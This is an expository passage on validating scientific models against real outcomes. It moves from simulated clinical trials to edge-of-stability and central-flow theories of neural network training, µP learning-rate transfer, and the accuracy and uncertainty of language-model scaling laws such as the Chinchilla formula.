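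Such a comparison can miss a dangerous combination of traits. Suppose an algorithm harms only patients who are unusually sensitive to insulin and digest food unusually slowly, and that 5% of patients have each trait. If the traits are unrelated, 0.25% of patients have both. If they always occur together, 5% have both, which is 20 times as many. A simulated cohort could therefore match the real frequency of each trait and still have the wrong number of patients at risk. Researchers would have to measure both traits in the same real patients to find the error.

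Pathmanathan and colleagues report that virtual cohorts often vary less than real patients. They suggest such a cohort might help plan a trial but not replace one. Too much variation may be acceptable in a safety test, where a few unrealistic patients only make the test harder to pass.

### Rare patients

Adding virtual patients reduces a simulated trial's statistical error but doesn't necessarily make the trial more representative. VICTRE had about nine times as many patients as the human trial. But its lead researcher, Badano (2021), explains in *In silico imaging clinical trials* that the virtual patients had only four breast sizes, each with one average density. All the simulated masses were the same size. The simulation also left out two types of lesion that made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial.

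Simulation is most attractive for rare types of patient, because clinical trials can't recruit many of them, but that also leaves little data to check the simulation against. VICTRE included 286 virtual patients with extremely dense breasts and predicted a gain of 0.066 for this group. The human trial had 21 such women, five of them with cancer, and reported results only for all women with dense breasts combined.

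The formula behind the 59-run rule shows how quickly the problem grows. To have a 95% chance of including at least one patient with a trait that affects one person in 1,000, a trial needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 patients

One patient would still be far too few to test a prediction about the group. A developer can generate thousands of virtual patients with the trait, but the equations and parameter ranges that determine their behaviour come mostly from more typical people.

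### Predictions made before the human results

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making predictions before a human trial's results are known. Uribe, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) propose this for radioactive cancer drugs in *Virtual Theranostic Trials*. They want to run simulations alongside real trials, register predictions in advance, and set explicit rules for when a wrong prediction means the model needs updating and when it means the model has failed. They cite VICTRE as a precedent, although it reproduced a trial that had already finished.

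Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a statistical method that lets virtual patients count towards the result of a human trial. Its developers applied it to fractures in the leads of implanted defibrillators. The more closely the simulated fracture rate matches the rate in real patients, the more virtual patients the analysts may add, up to a limit set in advance. The method penalises a simulation more for predicting too few fractures than for predicting too many. Virtual patients can make such a trial smaller, but they can't replace it, because the analysts need the human results to decide how much weight to give the virtual patients.

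## Theories of training dynamics tested against real training runs

A deep-learning theorist can often test a prediction by training a small network the same day, and can repeat the run as often as needed, whereas researchers who simulate a clinical trial may wait years for human results to compare with the simulation. Two theories make predictions definite enough for such tests. One predicts how sharply curved the loss becomes during training, and the other gives a rule for choosing a large network's learning rate from experiments on a small one.

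### The stability threshold

Gradient descent is Euler's method, used earlier to simulate the thrown ball, applied to a different equation. That equation describes the gradient flow, the smooth path straight downhill on the loss. Gradient descent approximates this path in steps, treating the slope as constant within each one. If the loss curves too sharply for the step size, the step overshoots the bottom.

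The simplest case is a loss with a single weight x and constant curvature a, L(x) = ½ax². The slope is ax, so one step with learning rate η gives

x_new = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step moves x to the other side of the minimum and further away from it. For a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 2/0.01 = 200.

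| Curvature a | Factor 1 − ηa | Distance after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 200 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 6.7 |

A real network has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. The sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction, which equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the loss were exactly quadratic, training would diverge whenever the sharpness was above 2/η. Many proofs that gradient descent works therefore assume that the sharpness stays below that value.

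### What networks do at the threshold

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during training and found that this assumption usually fails. They used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates the slope from the whole training set at every step. In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and after about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

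The calculation also predicts that the swings would keep growing, but they did not. The loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

Two further experiments are more convincing than repetitions of the first, because they changed the predicted threshold. In one, the team cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. In the other, they added momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. The quadratic calculation, which has no constants that could be adjusted to fit the results, gives a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η for one common form of momentum and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for another. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the thresholds are 380 and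 136. For each form and each value of β they tried, the sharpness levelled off at the calculated threshold.

They found the same pattern in eleven types of small network, each trained with two kinds of loss, and in three standard image networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 data. It also appeared in a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on Wikipedia text. Developers could avoid the edge of stability by taking tiny steps, but training would be very slow. For one of the image networks, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

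The 2/η rule was partly a blind prediction. Another group had already conjectured the behaviour from small-batch experiments, but had not tested it with full-batch experiments. The prediction was not completely blind, because a 2018 paper had noted that sharpness was close to 2/η at the end of full-batch training.

Cohen and colleagues report exceptions to the rule. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness often drops near the end of training. In very wide or shallow networks, or on easy data, it may never reach 2/η at ordinary learning rates. In some networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, the sharpness levelled off below the threshold when measured at the weights after each step, and just above it when measured between steps. Later testers would have some freedom to make the rule look right by choosing where to measure,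 so it would be better to fix the measurement point in advance.

The size of the error is less clear. The 2021 paper describes the gap between the sharpness and 2/η as minuscule for squared error and small but visible for cross-entropy. An engineer would want a number for each loss and a measure of how much it varies across networks.

The rule's main weakness is that its validation domain is full-batch gradient descent, which developers almost never use because calculating the slope from all the data at every step takes too much computation. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch. With SGD the sharpness does not always settle. Larger learning rates and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness, but nobody can calculate its level from the learning rate and batch size, whereas the full-batch rule gives a specific value.

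### Why training does not diverge

The quadratic calculation fails at the edge of stability because it treats the curvature as fixed. Damian and colleagues explained what happens instead by including one more term in the approximation of the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, set out the argument. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x from their average position w̄, along the most curved direction u. The slope at that point is approximately

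∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS u + ½x² ∇S

where S is the sharpness at w̄ and ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. The first term is the ordinary slope. The second pushes the weights back across the valley and produces the swings. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the third term moves the weights towards lower sharpness. This effect grows with x², so it hardly matters while the swings are small and becomes strong once they are large.

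This produces a cycle, which Damian and colleagues call self-stabilization. When the sharpness rises past 2/η, the swings grow, and the third term pushes the sharpness back below 2/η. The swings then shrink until the sharpness rises again. The older theory omitted this process, which keeps training stable, and that is a more serious fault than an inaccurate number. The 2008 diabetes simulator similarly omitted the extra effect of insulin at low glucose.

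Mathematicians have also tried to prove such results without approximation. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves in the same way and proves why its final sharpness is close to 2/η. A proof for a constructed function shows that the explanation is coherent, but not how accurate it is for a real network. Work on the theory continues, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

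### Central flows

The cycle is simple only when one direction is unstable. Usually several are, and the swings in each affect the others, often chaotically. Cohen and colleagues therefore predicted the average path of the weights instead of the individual swings, as engineers often calculate the average of a turbulent flow and not each eddy.

Over many steps the swings average to zero, so the second term in the slope disappears. The third term remains, because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights follow

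dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

This equation, with the right σ², is the central flow for one unstable direction. To find σ², the researchers require that the sharpness stay at exactly 2/η. The downward push from the swings must then cancel the natural rise in sharpness, which gives

σ² = −2 (∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|²

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the sharpness would rise by 0.5 per step without the swings, and |∇S|² is 1,000,000. Then σ² is 0.0001, so the swings have a typical size of 0.01. The theory also predicts that the swings add σ²/η to the average loss, which is 0.01 here. With several unstable directions, a matrix replaces σ², but the reasoning is the same.

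The central flow is calculated without calibrating it to the training run it predicts. But the condition that the sharpness stays at 2/η comes from earlier observations, not from the gradient descent rule alone, so meeting that condition doesn't test the flow. Testing it requires comparing its predictions for the path of the weights, the size of the swings and the loss with the training run.

Cohen and colleagues made these comparisons for six types of network, including a Transformer, with both squared error and cross-entropy. They trained the image networks on part of CIFAR-10 and the others on an artificial sorting task. In one example, the sharpness of an image network reached 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second direction became unstable around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while the plain gradient flow drifted further and further from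 them. The central flow also predicted the average size of the swings in each unstable direction, though the swings looked erratic.

The researchers derived similar equations for RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. RMSProp is Adam, a popular optimizer, without momentum. In the equations, unlike in the real optimizer, they could switch off the push towards lower curvature and leave everything else unchanged. Without it, the calculated path entered more sharply curved regions, the steps became smaller, and the loss fell more slowly. The push towards lower curvature therefore seems to speed up RMSProp, whereas in plain gradient descent it slows the fall in the loss.

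### Where central flows become inaccurate

The central flow gets less accurate as the learning rate rises. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate, and on some problems small errors in the predicted swings build up over time. The last two faults are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The predicted weights tend to be somewhat further from the real ones for RMSProp than for gradient descent.

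Cohen and colleagues leave it to future work to determine exactly when the approximation holds. A user can therefore tell whether the error will rise or fall if the learning rate goes up, but can't yet calculate its size for a new network. Mathematical bounds don't provide a useful estimate either. Even for the simpler question of how far gradient descent strays from the gradient flow, the existing bounds grow exponentially with training time and are far larger than the differences researchers observe, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from them about the actual error.

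The distance between predicted and actual weights is also hard to interpret, because a small change in the weights can matter a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. An error in the predicted loss would be easier to compare with a requirement.

These comparisons weren't strictly blind, since the same researchers developed the theory and chose the tests. However, they have published their code and a large set of raw results, so others could calculate and publish a central flow for a new network before training it. This blind test would be much cheaper than any in the engineering cases.

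Such a test would probably have to use a small network. Calculating a central flow requires repeatedly estimating the most curved directions and third derivatives of the loss, and the computation per step grows with the square of the number of unstable directions. The prediction therefore takes more computation than the training run, whereas engineers usually use a model because the experiment is too expensive. Cohen and colleagues expect the approximation to hold for larger networks, because others have seen the edge of stability at larger scales without noticeable differences. Those observations support the claim that the same process occurs in large networks, but they don't show how accurate the central flow would be there.

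The theory also covers only full-batch training. With small batches, random variation in the slope adds to the swings, and averaging over it is unsolved except in special cases. A large language model trained with Adam on random batches is outside the theory's validation domain because of its size, the random batches and Adam's use of momentum.

### Learning rates for wider networks

The second theory has a narrower aim and is closer to what developers do. Trying many learning rates on a large network is expensive, so developers want to find the best one on a small network and reuse it. This fails with the usual way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, meaning that each hidden layer has more neurons.

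A single neuron shows why. It adds up signals from n neurons in the layer before:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random with mixed signs, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. If each weight has a typical size of 1/√n, h stays about the same size however wide the network is.

The changes made by a training step don't cancel in this way. For a given training example, the slope with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight's own input, so all the changes push h in the same direction. An optimizer such as Adam moves every weight by roughly η, whatever the size of the slope. If the inputs are of size 1, one step changes h by about

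Δh ≈ ηn

At the same learning rate, a network 16 times as wide therefore changes 16 times as much per step. To keep the change constant, the developer has to divide the learning rate for these weights by 16. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, this rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096.

Other layers need other rules. The first layer receives the data, whose size does not depend on the width, so its learning rate with Adam stays the same. The contribution of the last layer has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, where the usual set-up shrinks it only by 1/√n. Simon and colleagues describe the general form as

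η = η₀ × (width)^c

The exponent c comes from theory, while developers tune η₀ on the small network and reuse it on the large one. The complete set of rules is called the maximal update parametrization, or µP. It serves much the same purpose as the dimensionless groups that reactor engineers match between a test facility and a power plant.

To choose the exponents, Yang and Hu studied in 2021 what happens as the width goes to infinity. With some exponents, the signals grow without bound or training has no effect. With the rest, either the network's hidden features barely change during training, which is known as the neural tangent kernel limit, or they change substantially however wide the network is. Useful networks usually have to learn new features, so µP uses exponents that let the features change.

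### Tests of the transfer

Yang and colleagues tested the rules in 2022 by training Transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text at a range of learning rates. According to Simon and colleagues, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard set-up but stayed nearly constant under µP. They also report that settings tuned on a small network remain nearly optimal on a production-size one, provided both are wide enough.

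Researchers have since extended the approach to depth, the number of layers. To keep the signals under control in a very deep network, a developer can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root. Both choices give a stable limit, but in realistic Transformers they lead to qualitatively different trained networks, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit is more important. A scaling rule for width alone also doesn't cover other ways large language models can grow, such as processing longer texts at once or adding attention heads, which let the network relate different parts of a text.

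It also doesn't cover the batch size, which has its own rules. For SGD, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of the weights almost unchanged. For optimizers such as Adam, theory suggests that the learning rate should instead rise with the square root of the batch size. A developer who enlarges the network and the batch together has to combine two rules, and evidence for each rule alone doesn't show that they work together.

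### Why infinite width does not explain the success

The argument for µP concerns the limit of infinite width and doesn't establish how quickly a network approaches that limit. Suppose the best value of η₀ in a network 4,096 neurons wide is 10% away from its infinite-width value. The argument is compatible with a difference that shrinks in inverse proportion to the width or to its fourth root. In the first case, the difference would be 160% at a width of 256, and tuning the small network would be almost useless. In the second, it would be only 20%, and the small network would be a good guide to the large one.

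The usual limit also differs from real training because it makes the network infinitely wide while the amount of data stays fixed. Real networks have widths far smaller than the number of training examples. A network with unlimited width and fixed data can fit those data perfectly, so this limit can't describe how performance improves as real networks grow. Simon and colleagues think a full explanation of transfer will probably need a limit in which the network and the data grow together.

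They cite three papers from 2024 and 2025 that offer a partial explanation. In these studies, a small set of spectral statistics (quantities derived from eigenvalues, such as the sharpness) converged quickly as the width increased under µP, and these statistics approximately determined the best settings. If the explanation holds, transfer works at ordinary widths because the few properties that matter for the learning rate converge early, even though the rest of the network is still far from its infinite-width limit.

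µP does better than central flows on blindness. A developer who transfers a learning rate fixes it before training the large network, so every use is a prediction made in advance. But the result is usually only a weak test. To find out how far the transferred value is from the best one, the developer would have to train the large network at several learning rates, which is the expense that µP is meant to avoid. At the largest sizes, the comparison error E = S − D therefore often has no measured D, for reasons of cost and not of principle as at Yucca Mountain.

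Even in smaller tests, how precisely researchers can locate the best learning rate depends on the spacing of the rates they try. If each rate is twice the last, they could miss a 20% shift in the best one. This may not matter to a developer, because the final loss changes little near the best learning rate. A more useful measure of error would be the extra loss from using the transferred rate instead of the best one.

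The stated domain, "sufficiently wide", is also vague. An engineer would want to know how wide that is for a given type of network and amount of data. On the FDA's scale, µP might have a high influence on the choice of learning rate, but the consequence of a wrong choice is usually modest. A bad learning rate wastes computing time and often shows up in the loss during training, but it would rarely harm anyone. µP's record therefore supports using it to set up training runs, but is weak evidence about whether a theory could support a decision with more at stake.

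### The case for a "learning mechanics"

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that such results are the beginnings of a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. Jeremy Cohen, the first author of both papers on the edge of stability, is one of the 14 authors, so the authors are partly assessing their own work. They expect a theory that would start from the rules of training and predict aggregate quantities such as loss and sharpness, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure and temperature without following every molecule.

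Proponents of a learning mechanics prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. That preference alone would not rule out regulatory use, since the NRC also wants realistic reactor codes to predict averages. But the theory's predictions would need quantified uncertainties, as those codes' predictions do.

The researchers who developed central flows have listed what makes their approximation worse, which begins to meet the demand that theorists state the limits of their theories. The equivalent for µP would be to state a minimum width.

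Much of the programme rests on what the authors call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a real network approximates an infinitely large one, as an engineer's mesh approximates a continuous flow. They acknowledge that nobody has made the idea precise or proved it, but they say that evidence of a general benefit from finite size that can't be had in any other way would refute it. If the hypothesis is right, theorists might be able to borrow a method from solution verification. They could train networks of three widths, check that the results converge at a steady rate, and estimate the remaining error from the trend.

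### Doubts about large language models

Critics of the programme doubt that it will extend to the most advanced language models. Most of its successes explain behaviour that experimenters had already noticed, which is easier than predicting something new. µP is the main practical exception, but developers can find similar scaling rules by experiment or, as the calculation for a single neuron suggests, derive them from much simpler models. µP's usefulness is therefore weak evidence for the wider programme.

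Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but argue that theories of small parts of the system can be useful without a theory of the whole. They cite µP as an example. This is a fair defence of the research, but a theory of one part supports claims only about that part. Knowing the right learning rate for a language model, for example, doesn't help predict how it will answer a question.

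The authors don't expect learning mechanics to predict such behaviour directly. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. They hope learning mechanics will help interpretability researchers test their assumptions, for example that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Critics point out that even a complete theory of this kind would not identify the algorithm a particular network had learned, which an auditor might need to know.

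Another doubt is that the equations for central flows and µP apply to a network trained on almost any data, while what a language model can do depends heavily on its training text. Some critics conclude that theorists should study the structure of data instead of the training process. But data can't be the whole explanation, since two learning methods can generalize differently from the same examples. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary, and they list a theory of natural data among their ten open problems.

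## Scaling laws used to predict larger models

µP helps developers set the learning rate of a large network, but it doesn't predict how well the network will perform. For that they use scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of small training runs and extend to larger ones. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, note that these forecasts guide decisions costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

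In engineering terms, the small runs are calibration data and the large run is the validation experiment. In the best case, a developer fits the formula to the small runs, publishes a prediction, then trains the large network and compares its result with the prediction. More often, researchers start with runs that are already finished, fit the formula to the smaller ones and check it against the largest. This held-out test is weaker than a blind prediction because the researchers may have chosen their formula after seeing the large runs' results.

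### The Chinchilla formula

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. Scaling laws predict the average of this loss over many tokens.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

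L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, usually called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. (E and D have different meanings here than in V&V 20, where they are the comparison error and the measured data.)

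Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give the fitted constants as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Hoffmann's team also trained a larger model, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens for each parameter, or 1.4 trillion in all. For this model the formula gives

406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 = 0.085

410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 = 0.142

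L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92 nats

A loss of 1.92 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e^−1.92, or about 15%. The prediction is an extrapolation, because the training runs used to fit the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so a developer with ten times the compute could make both N and D about 3.2 times larger. The formula predicts that the loss would then fall by 0.067 nats, or 3.5%. An error of a few percent in a predicted loss can therefore be as large as the effect of a tenfold difference in compute.

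### A regularity without a derivation

Nobody derived these constants from the rules of training. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws as simple empirical laws, compare them to those of Kepler and Hooke, and list predicting them among the field's open problems. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Theorists have derived power laws in simplified models of learning, but no theory yet gives reliable exponents across realistic architectures and data sets.

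The fitted exponents also change from one collection of runs to another. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two collections and got values of 0.27 and 0.34 for α. When they used only the runs that took the least compute, the values rose to 0.39 and 0.52. A physical constant would not depend on which experiments were used to measure it. Bryant and Liu (2026) state in *Practical Scaling Laws* that a fit holds only for one architecture family, one source of data and one training recipe, because changing any of these alters the constants.

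Reactor engineers who extrapolate from a small test facility can cite dimensionless groups matched between the facility and the reactor as support, whereas a developer who extends a scaling law relies mainly on the trend having continued before.

### GPT-4 and the dispute over model size

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, which relates loss L to training compute C alone, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value. This was a blind prediction in the engineers' sense. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and compute, so outsiders could not repeat the test, and one success is not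 enough to estimate the typical error.

Predicting a loss and choosing the best size for a network are separate uses of a scaling law, and on the second the early work disagreed. For a fixed budget, a developer has to divide the compute between a larger network and more data. In the Chinchilla formula, the best division is where a small shift either way gains as much as it loses:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

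Because compute is proportional to ND, the best network size grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a is about 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had estimated 0.73 in 2020, using a formula in which size and data interact. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data, while Hoffmann's increases both by a factor of 3.2. Hoffmann's team tested its rule by building Chinchilla, which outperformed an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters that was trained with similar compute.

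Later work traced most of the disagreement to experimental details. Videau and colleagues summarise two explanations from 2024. Pearce and Song found that the teams had counted parameters differently. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small network. Porian and colleagues pointed to the compute used by the last layer, the warm-up period at the start of training, and optimizer tuning. These choices matter most in small networks, so they changed the slope of the trend that Kaplan's team extended to large ones. The teams in the BEMUSE exercise disagreed for similar reasons when they simulated the same reactor accident.

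### A confidence interval fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann's team estimated the exponent a in three ways. The third used the formula above and gave an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, doubted that a few hundred runs could determine the exponent so precisely. They had no access to the original data, so they recovered it from a published graph, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five as outliers.

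They then estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program draws 240 runs at random from the 240 available, allowing repeats, and fits the formula to them. It repeats this 4,000 times. The spread of the results gave a standard error of 0.018 for a, so an 80% interval would be about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. Hoffmann's team would have needed around 600,000 training runs to reach the published precision.

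One of the original authors later confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which, with the settings it used, made it stop before finding the best constants. It also stopped early in each refit of the team's own bootstrap, so the constants barely moved from their starting point. The results were therefore nearly identical, which made the interval look tiny. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the same graph and found an interval about 0.045 wide.

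The paper had also printed rounded constants. The table shows how much each problem changes the prediction for Chinchilla.

| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded, as printed | 1.6900 | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.9367 |
| Unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9209 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term 15% larger. The refit changes the total by only 0.05 nats, but it has a higher floor and about half the data term. This is the non-uniqueness that Oreskes and colleagues found in groundwater models, and it matters most far from the data. For a network with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and training data, the gap between the unrounded constants and the refit almost doubles, to 0.10 nats. The original constants also imply about 70 training tokens per parameter,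 while the refit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla based on its other two methods.

An uncertainty budget for this prediction would list separately the uncertainty from the choice of runs, the fitting program, the rounding and the form of the equation. Hoffmann's interval was meant to cover only the choice of runs, and it was far too small because the fitting program stopped too early. Engineers would count this as a numerical error and look for it during solution verification, for example by tightening the program's stopping rule and checking that the constants don't change.

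### Tests on runs left out of the fit

Even a program that finds the best fit can leave the prediction poorly determined. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published collections of runs, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. They extended each fit to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Imperfect fitting caused some of that range, but in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

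The choice of formula adds another source of error. *Skaling*, from researchers at Meta, examines an assumption built into the Chinchilla formula, that extra data lower the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the network. Videau and colleagues estimated how the loss changes across hundreds of runs and found that increasing size and data together helps more than the formula allows. They added one exponent, k:

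L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. On their two main collections, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45.

To test the formulas on high-compute runs, they sorted the runs in Farseer, a public collection, into 14 groups by the number of training tokens per parameter. They left out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in all, and fitted each formula to the rest. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss. The last column is for a simple power law in compute, fitted separately to each group.

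| Training regime | Tokens per parameter | Chinchilla | Skaling | Separate power laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 1.8–7 | 1.52% | 0.45% | 1.32% |
| Near optimal | 10–40 | 3.47% | 0.88% | 0.77% |
| Overtrained | 56–158 | 1.94% | 0.42% | 0.86% |
| All groups | 1.8–158 | 2.34% | 0.60% | 0.99% |

The Chinchilla formula was least accurate in the near-optimal range, where developers following Hoffmann's advice would use it. Its 3.47% error is about as large as the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute in the worked example. This comparison is rough because the Farseer runs used different data and a different training recipe.

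This problem was hard to detect from how well a formula fit the runs inside the tested range. On the same collection, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss among those runs. A regulator shown only that figure would have no reason to expect a problem with larger runs.

The new formula was not always much more accurate than the Chinchilla formula. On seven still larger Farseer runs, its error was 2.31%, compared with 2.46% for the Chinchilla formula. On three large runs from Meta's own collection, its error was 0.70%, compared with 5.17%. On Hoffmann's original data, where k was closer to 1, the two formulas were about equally accurate. The Farseer test was also not blind, because the runs were public before Videau and colleagues chose their formula.

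Bryant and Liu examined where the formula must fail. As the amount of data shrinks to zero, it predicts an infinite loss, although a model that has learned nothing still has a finite one. It can't represent overfitting, in which a large network memorises a small data set and gets worse on new text. It also treats repeated text as new. When they tested it on held-out runs that used a lot of compute, its typical error was about 2% on Hoffmann's data and 9% on a collection in which developers had reused the same text several times.

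One team proposed a formula with eight constants, which had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes an even more general formula and also reports that it extrapolates better than rival formulas. Blind predictions would be a better way to compare the formulas, since each team finds its own the most accurate.

### Predictions made in advance

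A few recent predictions come close to that standard. Before the run was complete, Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered a forecast of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the smaller models, reports that the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which took 1/300 of the run's compute.

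The prediction for that run seems to have been one of the team's better ones. *Meta Models* (2026) gives the team's average error over seven large runs as 0.018 nats, which would be 0.2% only if the average loss were 9 nats, and such models have far lower losses. The team's predictions were still much more accurate than those of a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs, which missed the same seven by 0.149 nats on average, eight times as much. The team had trained three copies at each of the two lower budgets but only one at the highest, so nobody knows how much the largest model's loss would vary between repeats.

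Scaling laws can also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of particle collisions, then trained five larger models using up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the prediction.

Both projects used a single recipe for the small and large runs, but even then, leaving out part of the formula can cause large errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law without the floor E to the five smallest models in the public Pythia family, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters. The prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 nats too low. Over a narrow range of small models, a curve without a floor can look much like one that is about to level off, but it keeps falling at the same relative rate.

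### Attaching uncertainty to the extrapolation

Most scaling-law forecasts are single numbers. Researchers who add an uncertainty interval often use standard regression formulas, which assume that the equation is right and that errors on large runs will resemble those on small ones. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in simulations that such intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when the forecast is for more compute than the existing runs used.

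Bayesian methods start from a wide range of possible curves, called the prior, and give more weight to those that fit the observed small runs. The result is a probability distribution for the loss at a larger scale, which is wide if many different curves fit those runs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that a developer deciding whether to pay for more compute needs to know how uncertain the prediction is. For example, a curve that has been flat so far may have reached its floor or may be about to drop.

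Their method uses a neural network to do the Bayesian calculation. They generate artificial scaling curves, some smooth, some with sudden changes of slope and some that rise before falling. They hide the later part of each curve and train the network to predict a probability distribution for it. Given a few real measurements, the trained network produces a forecast with its uncertainty almost immediately. They report that its forecasts and uncertainty estimates were better than those from the more common Bayesian methods they tried, especially when data were scarce.

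The distribution depends on which artificial curves the team chose to include. If the visible part of a curve ends in a decline, the training examples never contain a later break. Lee and colleagues left out such cases because almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, which would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. That is reasonable for planning a budget, but someone relying on the forecast for safety would want to know how likely such a break is, and the method assumes there won't be one. The 59-run rule for reactor codes depends on the analysts' choices in the same way.

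Mlodozeniec and Frei bound the predicted loss without using probabilities. Their algorithm finds the highest and lowest predictions among all fits whose error on the small runs is within a chosen tolerance of the best, and proves that no such fit predicts a loss outside those bounds. The proof removes any doubt about the fitting program, but the bounds cover only one formula at a time. If the Chinchilla formula is wrong, the true loss may be outside them.

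Bryant and Liu, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, use conformal prediction, which sets the width of a prediction interval from a formula's errors on runs not used to fit it. Those errors include any caused by the equation having the wrong form, so the interval accounts for them too. However, the method's usual guarantee requires the new run to be of the same kind as those earlier runs, and a run 300 times larger may not be.

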